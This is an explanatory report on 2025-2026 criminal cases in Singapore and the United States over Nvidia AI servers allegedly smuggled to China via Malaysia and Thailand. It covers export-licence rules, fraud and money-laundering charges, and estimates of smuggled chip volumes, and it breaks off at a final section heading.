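# Prosecutions over the smuggling of Nvidia AI servers to China through Southeast Asia, 2025

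## US export controls and the route through Southeast Asia

In 2025, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States brought criminal cases over Nvidia chips and servers containing them. Nvidia is an American company whose processors train and run most large AI models. The goods went to or through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. US prosecutors allege that the real destination was China and that the defendants smuggled the goods and exported them without a license. Singapore's prosecutors allege that the defendants defrauded the companies that supplied the servers. Malaysia, a stop on several of the alleged routes, began that year to require permits for US-made AI chips leaving the country.

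The chips at issue are Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro sell AI servers, which are computers built around several GPUs, usually eight. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one smuggler's order for servers with 2,400 H100s at $120 million. That is $50,000 a chip, or about $400,000 for an eight-GPU server.

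### The licence requirement since 2022

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require a licence for sending the most capable GPUs to China. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that the rule also covered computers containing these chips, so sending a Dell server with one inside to China requires a licence too.

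Officials have given more than one reason for the controls. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to chips "critical for military advantage". The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), which announced one of the US cases, lists military modernisation, the design and testing of weapons of mass destruction, and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave a broader aim in September 2022, saying that the United States should hold "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, starts from that statement. The broader aim helps explain why the controls apply to Chinese shopping and video companies as well as arms makers.

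In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened and widened the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence for sales to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, but it lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, argues in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the US ban made smuggling more attractive. It cites a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in smuggled AI chips between April and July.

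The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. Until then, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a data-centre vendor's summary, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications. It now decides them case by case, for chips up to the performance of the H200. The text in the Federal Register sets the terms:

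- A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States.
- The seller must show that US customers get their orders on normal lead times, and that the China order takes no factory capacity away from them.
- The recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Introl also reports a third-party testing requirement and a 25% tariff. Sending an H200 to China without a licence is therefore still unlawful in December 2026, as it was in 2025.

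Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips, but far fewer have arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) put the number in mainland China at about 40,000. American reluctance does not seem to be the main reason so few have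 arrived, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

### Why a sale to Singapore could be lawful

Four terms recur in the cases. The end user is the company that will keep and use the goods, as declared to the seller and the authorities. Diversion means sending the goods to a different user or country. Transshipment is moving goods through an intermediate country on the way to another, which is ordinary trade unless someone lies about it. Re-export is sending US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another.

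When the shipments in the 2025 cases took place, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not in practice require a licence for an AI server merely because it was going to Singapore or Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced worldwide licensing, but BIS never enforced it. A US maker could sell to a Singapore company without a licence if the company had no Chinese headquarters or parent and the maker did not know that the server would go on to China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated the rule on Chinese parents, and a legal commentary on Mondaq concluded that exporters cannot rely on the recipient's location alone.

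A little-known Southeast Asian company that ordered thousands of GPUs might also have planned to install them in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to Chinese customers. Grunewald describes this as generally legal, so long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The seller might therefore not be able to tell whether an order was for a lawful rental business or for smuggling.

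The onward shipment to China was subject to US export rules, which cover exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. American-made goods remain subject to these rules abroad. For goods made elsewhere, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology or software. This rule matters a great deal for Nvidia because most of its chips are made in Taiwan. A server can go from Taiwan to Singapore to Malaysia without entering the United States, but whoever sends it on to China still needs a US licence.

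Other governments need not enforce that claim. In March 2025, K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that Singapore expects companies to take account of other countries' "unilateral" export controls but enforces only its own laws (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Singapore could, however, prosecute a false statement about where the servers were going.

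### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the destination alone can make a licence necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Goods for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. A sale like those in the Singapore case, from an American maker to a small local company, would now need a licence for the initial export.

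The rule also requires a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the site will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 H100 chips by their published specifications, or 95 servers, which is small for a commercial data centre. Sites linked into one system count together. A site that starts serving Chinese companies later can also trigger the requirement, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. Foreign-made equipment is not exempted for containing only a small share of American parts. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.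 Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. In the same document, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing under US export controls. Sellers have already reacted. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders.

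Congress is considering further controls. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the rental of GPUs through the cloud, by 369 votes to 22, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification in the chips themselves. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research group BISI, predicted that industry would resist it over cost and complexity.

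### One server, four sets of records

Shanmugam's account makes it possible to follow a single server, with the warning that he called his own information very preliminary.

Dell or Super Micro sells the server to a company in Singapore and has a record of the order and whatever the buyer told it about the end user. Those records may be in the United States, and Shanmugam said Singapore would need information and documents from there.

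The server then enters Singapore, where the authorities have customs-related documents declaring its final destination. Investigators suspected that these declarations were untrue. Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders".

The server then goes to Malaysia, perhaps to a data centre or only to a warehouse. Any record of its arrival, installation or departure is held there, and Singapore asked Malaysia for that information too.

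The last step, into China, is the least certain. In March 2025 Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone on from Malaysia, but would not say where. The Florida indictment does allege completed shipments to China, through Malaysia and Thailand, using falsified paperwork. If a server leaves Malaysia under false papers, the most accurate official record may be made by Chinese customs on arrival. China has little reason to share that record with American prosecutors, and selling the chips inside China is legal.

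Published trade statistics measure this step imprecisely. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Its *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the gap does not prove smuggling. Chinese customs record the country where goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold legally through a third country could widen the gap. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

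CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes linking the records of chip shipments. The US government would certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved logistics companies, which would carry digital waybills and report to BIS.

### How many GPUs reached China

Published totals for smuggled chips are estimates that start from known or alleged cases and scale up to account for undetected ones.

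CNAS made the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling to China in June 2025. It modelled two methods: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that serve as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they buy. It ran the model many times, choosing values for unknowns such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders at random from plausible ranges. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

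Epoch AI's report of April 2026 is the most complete newer estimate. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100, because smugglers have moved on to Nvidia's newer B200, which has more than twice that power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI also compared its figures with those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter that had extended the CNAS model into 2025. The 90% ranges are in brackets.

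| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three are less independent than they appear in the table, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method.

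Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. First, it added up allegations from indictments and journalism, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for error, and scaled up for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, a rough agreement that is mildly reassuring.

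The export side depends heavily on a guess about what share of diverted chips has been detected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of them, with a median of 25% (a footnote in the same report gives the upper end as 60%). It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two entries make up nearly nine tenths of the list of allegations: the US case against people linked to Super Micro, and the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips was smuggled. The completed exports in the Florida indictment, 400 A100s, are equivalent to only 126 H100s.

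Later work mostly suggests higher figures. C4ADS (2026), a research group that reviewed trade data and six months of government records, wrote that its findings almost certainly understate the diversion. The highest recent figure comes from Nanos and colleagues, who wrote in December 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, but gave no range. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers needs over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts could mean as much as $37 billion of equipment. The public trade statistics that Nanos and colleagues cite show at least $11 billion for 2026. Much of the remainder presumably comes from earlier years and from their private data, which outsiders cannot check.

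## Singapore's fraud charges and the question of DeepSeek

Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore enforces export controls agreed among countries, but not those one country imposes alone, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case*. The United States imposed its chip restrictions alone, so the lack of a US licence is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Shanmugam repeated this position in April 2026, when an MP asked about a new US indictment over AI servers. He added that the US had not approached Singapore with any information about Singapore firms in that case, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026).

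Dishonestly making a false statement to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, regardless of the goods or their final destination. Prosecutors therefore based the case on what the server buyers told the sellers.

### What section 424B requires

The main charge is under section 424B of the Penal Code, which came into force on 28 July 2023, about four months before the earliest statement in the case. The law firm Rajah & Tann prints the full text in Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence to Deal with Technologically Enabled and Complex Fraudulent* (2023). A person commits the offence by doing any of these things "fraudulently or dishonestly":

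- making a false representation
- failing to disclose information that the person has a legal duty to disclose
- abusing a position in which the person should protect someone else's financial interests

The server charges all use the first of these. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both, for each charge.

Parliament created the offence for frauds in which it is hard to find a victim. The standard example is the manipulation of LIBOR, a London interest rate that many financial contracts used as a benchmark. Banks submitted false figures, but prosecutors had trouble showing who had relied on them. Singapore's older offence of cheating requires proof that someone was deceived, but section 424B does not, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). The false statement need not even be material, that is, important to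 the person who heard it.

In the server case, the prosecution has to prove that the accused made the statement or conspired to make it, that it was untrue, and that they acted dishonestly or fraudulently. It doesn't have to prove that Dell believed the statement or would have refused the sale had it known the truth. Shanmugam defined fraud more narrowly at his press conference in March 2025, telling a reporter that it means making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have. His definition is closer to the offence of cheating than to section 424B.

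Prosecutors mainly allege that officers of a Singapore company, Aperia International, or of its sister companies told suppliers that one of those companies would be the end user of the servers. If Aperia bought a server to resell it, the statement was false, even if the next owner was also in Singapore. Prosecutors can therefore win without showing that any server reached China, though evidence of a Chinese buyer would help by explaining the motive for lying.

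Dishonesty is probably the harder part to prove. The ministry says that the section does not cover genuine business mistakes or contractual disputes. A company could honestly plan to keep its servers and later decide to sell them, in which case its original statement was true when made. A defendant might also argue that the suppliers were paid in full and so lost nothing. The prosecution can answer that the ministry describes the offence as covering schemes intended to cause either a wrongful gain or a wrongful loss.

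Some evidence also suggests that the suppliers had reason to care where their servers went. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and check that those customers still had the servers. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus, another server maker, of any wrongdoing.

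Shanmugam at first said that if the customs declarations were untrue, "our agencies would have been defrauded", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript. The fraud charges that followed instead concern statements to suppliers. This probably makes the prosecution's task easier, because investigators may need little more than Aperia's own sales records to show that it was not the end user. To show that a customs declaration gave the wrong final destination, they would need records from Malaysia or beyond, which Singapore has had difficulty getting.

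### The raids and the charges of 2025

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. Shanmugam said that the tip did not come from any government and that the United States had made no request in the matter. Mothership's *3 men, aged 40-51, charged with fraud in S'pore* (2025) reports that police and Singapore Customs arrested nine people in a joint operation on 26 February 2025. A Reuters reporter at the press conference said 22 locations were raided. Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies.

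The next day, prosecutors charged three of the men:

- Alan Wei Zhaolun, a Singaporean, was chief executive of Aperia International.
- Aaron Woon Guo Jie, also a Singaporean, was its head of sales.
- Li Ming, a Chinese national, had no position at Aperia that police have described. His charge concerned another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, which police say he controlled.

Police describe no dealings between Li's firm and the Aperia companies and have set out the two groups' alleged offences separately, though press coverage often treats them as one "Nvidia chips case". A court could convict one group and acquit the other.

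The first charges did not name the suppliers. Prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of conspiring in 2024 to tell a supplier that the servers would go to nobody beyond the authorised "ultimate consignee", the party named as the final recipient. They accused Li of telling a supplier in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. Wei and Woon's alleged statement was a promise about the future, so prosecutors will presumably have to show that the pair did not mean to keep it when they made it.

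Shanmugam warned on 3 March that the charges might change as information came in. techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* reports that on 6 March, Wei and Woon each received a second charge, of conspiring to defraud Super Micro in 2024. Prosecutors also amended the February charges, according to VOI's *Three Men Accused Of Dell And Super Micro In Server Fraud Cases*, and the charges now named the suppliers.

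### The charges of 2026

Prosecutors charged no one else for more than a year. On 2 April 2026 they charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with one count of conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that the conspiracy ran from November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids, and that the three falsely told Dell that Aperia International would be the end user.

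Prosecutors expanded the case in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) lists eight fraud charges against each of the three Aperia officers, over statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Prosecutors also charged companies for the first time. Three of them, Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), make up what police call the Aperia Group. The fourth was Luxuriate Your Life.

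In the July charges, prosecutors also accuse Lim and Woon of each receiving about S$1.2 million in their personal bank accounts, of which about S$1 million was the benefit of crime. They accuse Wei of receiving S$5.8 million, including S$3.2 million in criminal benefits, and of putting another S$38 million in criminal benefits towards a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). The house is a "good class bungalow", Singapore's term for a large detached house in one of its most exclusive areas. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Wei bought it between July and October 2024. Police have barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

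Li's two fraud charges concern what he told Super Micro in November 2023. Police allege he falsely said that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and rent them out, and that he was an employee there. Renting out servers can be lawful, so the first statement would have given Super Micro an innocent reason for the order. Super Micro may not have cared whether Li was an employee or the person in control, but section 424B doesn't require the prosecution to show that it did.

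Li also faces three other charges. He is accused of fraudulent trading, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years, for knowingly taking part in running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose. He is also accused of helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and of abetting another company's director in neglecting his duties. Police did not name the other companies.

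### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies. Shi, a Chinese national, was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

Shi's 41 charges are for money laundering, though news reports disagree about this. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports from the police statement that the charges fall under Singapore's 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime, and that police described the offences as money laundering. The summary of CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) agrees. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) calls the charges money laundering in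 one sentence and consenting to fraud by false representation in the next. The confusion may come from the title of the police statement, the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), which continues "involving fraud by false representation" to describe the wider case.

The sources also disagree, to a smaller degree, about the date. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) gives 12 November, but in a statement issued that day the Ministry of Home Affairs still counted only four people charged, which fits 13 November better.

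Fraud and laundering require the prosecution to prove different things. The prosecution does not accuse Shi of lying to Dell or Super Micro. It alleges that Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, which made them the benefits of a crime, and that Superphi and NJ Global had reasonable grounds to believe this when they acquired them. Shi is allegedly liable because he consented to the purchases as an officer of both Superphi and NJ Global. "Reasonable grounds to believe" sounds easier to prove than dishonesty, but if a court finds that Aperia International committed no fraud, the charges against Shi should fail too.

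The new charges may also strengthen the older ones. If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies, it was not their end user, and prosecutors can show that from transactions between companies in Singapore. They would still need to match the servers to particular statements to suppliers, and to show that Aperia already planned the sales when it made those statements. The 41 sales in about nine months make it less believable that Aperia changed its plans afterward, at least for the later orders.

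Boult (2026), writing for an identity-verification company in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, puts the purchases at more than US$100 million. If the total was $100 million, the 917 servers cost about $109,000 each on average, far below the roughly $400,000 each implied by a smuggler's order for eight-GPU H100 servers. At that higher price, 917 servers would have cost about $367 million, so either the true total is well above $100 million or many of the servers were cheaper models. Officials have said only that the servers in the wider case may contain Nvidia chips, so the 7,336 GPUs that 917 eight-GPU servers would hold is not a reliable count.

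Shi faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each count. Each company faces a maximum fine per count of S$1 million or twice the value of the alleged benefits, whichever is greater. If a court took the full price of the servers as the benefit, the companies' fines could total more than US$200 million.

The charges in mid-November 2026 were as follows.

| Accused | Role | Fraud charges | Other charges |
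| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia | 8 | 3 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia | 8 | 1 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | 8 | 1 money laundering |
| Aperia International | Company | 5 | none |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Company | 2 | none |
| A-Speed Infotech | Company | 1 | none |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 | 3 (fraudulent trading, computer misuse, company law) |
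| Luxuriate Your Life | Company | 2 | none |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global | none | 41 money laundering |
| Superphi | Company | none | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Company | none | 35 money laundering |

These are all allegations. As of 1 July 2026, the first four individuals had not entered pleas, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money* (2026). Wei and the three Aperia companies had a pre-trial conference set for 14 August. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

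Wei's lawyers at WongPartnership said in July that he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge. They asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and said that the deals involved suppliers and customers in several countries, whose rules the companies had to follow. US chip rules did change repeatedly in the period, but Wei is charged with fraud, not with misreading an export rule. Confusion about American law could help him show that he was not dishonest, for example if he misunderstood what a supplier meant by "end user", but it would not affect whether his statements were false.

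### The DeepSeek question

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant that it had developed at a fraction of the cost of US models. The launch caused US technology stocks to lose about $1 trillion in value and raised the question of how DeepSeek had built the assistant despite US restrictions on Chinese access to chips. Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that DeepSeek had evaded export controls to build its R1 model. US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

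The Singapore arrests came about a month later, and many people assumed a connection. Gao and Hawkins mention local media reports that police had arrested people for shipping Nvidia chips in violation of US sanctions, but prosecutors charged them with fraud. The Straits Times, in a report carried by The Star, wrote that the charges came after Singapore had drawn attention in the DeepSeek inquiry. In November 2026 Tan still wrote that the case "came to light after" that inquiry. The order of events is correct, but it does not show that the inquiry led to the case.

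On 3 March 2025, Shanmugam denied that the American inquiry had prompted the case. "This case is unrelated," he said of the suggested link to the evasion of US export controls, and he pointed to the anonymous tip. When Bloomberg asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he did not rule out DeepSeek as a buyer. He replied that Singapore knew the servers had gone to Malaysia, and that it would share more at an appropriate time.

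Nvidia's accounts added to the suspicion because Singapore made up 22% of the company's billings in one quarter, more than any country except the United States. On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. The rest of the revenue billed to businesses in Singapore involved no shipment into the country. A multinational can pay through a Singapore office for chips that go straight to a data centre elsewhere, so the 22% is poor evidence of smuggling through Singapore.

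The 1% figure is weak evidence against it, though. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, and 1% of that would pay for more than 3,000 H100 servers at $400,000 each. The figure may also exclude the kind of sale at issue. Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Dell, so when Dell sells a server to Aperia, Nvidia's customer is Dell, and Nvidia may not count the chips as delivered to Singapore.

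The dates make the DeepSeek theory possible. Prosecutors allege false statements from November 2023 onwards, and sales to Shi's companies from May 2024, so some of the servers could have reached China before DeepSeek released its assistant. To confirm the theory, investigators would need evidence such as servers in a DeepSeek data centre with serial numbers matching Aperia's orders, or payments traced to DeepSeek.

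The later Singapore charges do not show whether the servers reached DeepSeek. The Singapore Police Force named neither DeepSeek nor any destination in China in its statements of April and July 2026. The charges against Shi cover one further sale of the servers, to Superphi and NJ Global, but do not identify who received them next. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published the day before Shi's charges, describes a police inquiry into whether servers had gone on from Malaysia, but gives no finding. A trial may not settle the question either, because prosecutors can prove fraud on the suppliers without identifying the final user.

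## US charges of unlicensed export and smuggling

Unlike prosecutors in Singapore, US prosecutors can charge people with exporting without a licence. They have also had easier access to evidence, because most of the defendants lived in the United States and bought their chips there. American agents could search offices, read phones and follow bank transfers without asking another government for help.

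### The three offences

The main charge is under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises the licence rules. The act makes it a crime to wilfully export a controlled item without the required licence, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Each violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

"Wilfully" is usually the hard part to prove. Courts generally take it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. An exporter who honestly believed that a server would stay in Malaysia therefore has a defence to the criminal charge, though BIS can still impose a civil fine.

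Smuggling, in these cases, means knowingly sending goods out of the United States contrary to US law. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison. The charge depends largely on the same facts as the ECRA charge, since the export is unlawful because it lacked a licence. It is narrower in one way, because ECRA also covers re-exports. Sending a Taiwan-made server from Malaysia to China could support an ECRA charge but would be a poor fit for a smuggling charge.

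Money laundering carries up to 20 years in prison per count. Unlike the charges against Shi Bingzhe in Singapore, a US laundering charge does not always depend on an earlier crime. It can also cover moving money into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, so a Chinese buyer's payment for smuggled chips can qualify even if the buyer earned the money legally.

The destination matters far more in US cases than in Singapore, where a lie to the supplier can be enough. Prosecutors must show that the server was going to China, or to a buyer or place that required a licence, and that the defendant knew it. They don't have to show that anyone lied to the supplier, but such lies are often some of their best evidence, because people seldom falsify paperwork for a sale they believe is legal.

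US prosecutors can also bring a case without Malaysian records, because US export regulations treat goods that pass through one country on the way to another as an export to the final country. If a sender in Los Angeles ships GPUs to Kuala Lumpur intending them to go on to China, the shipment needs a licence for export to China from the start. Prosecutors therefore avoid the gap in the records that has troubled Singapore's investigators, but they need good evidence of what the sender intended.

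In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people, Zheng, English and Kelly, over planned exports through Thailand. Orders in October 2023 and April 2024 both failed, but a failed plan can still be a crime. English allegedly signed a certificate for the second order, of 500 servers, naming a Thailand-based company as the end user. Prosecutors also have text messages in which the three allegedly discussed "fake" corporate niceties and the value of the chips in China. The certificate is evidence in the American case of what the three had agreed to do, whereas in Singapore it might have been an offence in itself under section 424B if English signed it dishonestly.

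### ALX Solutions

In August 2025, federal authorities in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two 28-year-old Chinese nationals. Geng was a lawful permanent resident and Yang had overstayed a visa, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Their company, ALX Solutions, was a three-person firm in El Monte, near Los Angeles. PC Gamer reported that Geng handled its finances and Yang was its secretary.

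Prosecutors accused Geng and Yang of "knowingly and willfully" exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips and other technology to China between October 2022 and July 2025. The chips included H100s, according to GMA News' *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. Neither the defendants nor their company, ALX, had applied for a licence. They had founded ALX shortly after the licence requirement began, which is suggestive but would be weak evidence on its own.

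Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites and found a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other people's goods, so these companies were unlikely to be the end users of AI chips. Prosecutors also allege that ALX put a false label on the December shipment, which contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China.

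ALX had received no money from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but that alone is weak evidence, because a forwarder does not normally buy the goods it handles. The payments it did receive are stronger evidence, because they came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one company in China in January 2024. By then, a sale to any company headquartered in China needed a licence, wherever the chips went. If the company that paid was also the buyer, the payment could therefore be almost as incriminating as a record of delivery to Shenzhen.

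Agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones shortly before the Justice Department announced the case. Prosecutors say they found messages between the two about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export laws. These messages may be the strongest evidence, because they would help prove both the destination and the defendants' knowledge. The shipping records and payments could show where the chips were probably going, but a defendant might still plead ignorance of the law.

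### Janford Realtor

On 19 November 2025, agents arrested four people in a Florida case. The Justice Department described two as US citizens: Hon Ning Ho, who was born in Hong Kong and lived in Tampa, and Brian Raymond, of Huntsville, Alabama. It described the other two as Chinese nationals: Cham Li, of San Leandro, California, and Jing Chen, who lived in Tampa on a student visa.

Ho and Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that the four conspired from September 2023 to November 2025 to use the company as a front to buy GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through an electronics company in Alabama. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia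 GPUs.

The US charges can reach people whom a fraud charge like Singapore's might miss, as Raymond's alleged role shows. If a supplier knows where the chips are going, the buyer has not deceived that supplier, so a case based on lies to the supplier is harder to make. Under ECRA, the supplier can be a conspirator. Raymond's knowledge is likely to be central at any trial, since selling GPUs to a company in Florida requires no export licence. The Justice Department's announcement mentions false paperwork and fake contracts but gives little detail on what each defendant knew.

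Prosecutors describe four exports. The first two delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government is seeking to take ownership of the 50 H200s through forfeiture.

The conspirators allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China to fund the scheme. SFist (2025), citing Bay Area News Group, reported that the money came from two Chinese companies registered in Hong Kong. If all of it paid for the A100s, the price was about $9,700 a chip. The payments probably did not cover all four orders, because ten eight-GPU H100 servers alone would have cost about $4 million at the $400,000 each implied by one smuggler's order.

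The charges vary a good deal between the defendants.

| Defendant | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hon Ning Ho | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Brian Raymond | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cham Li | 1 | 1 | none |
| Jing Chen | 1 | 1 | none |

Each also faces one count of conspiring to violate ECRA and one of conspiring to launder money. If each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years, Ho's maximum terms add up to 330 years, but judges rarely order defendants to serve maximum sentences one after another.

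### Operation Gatekeeper

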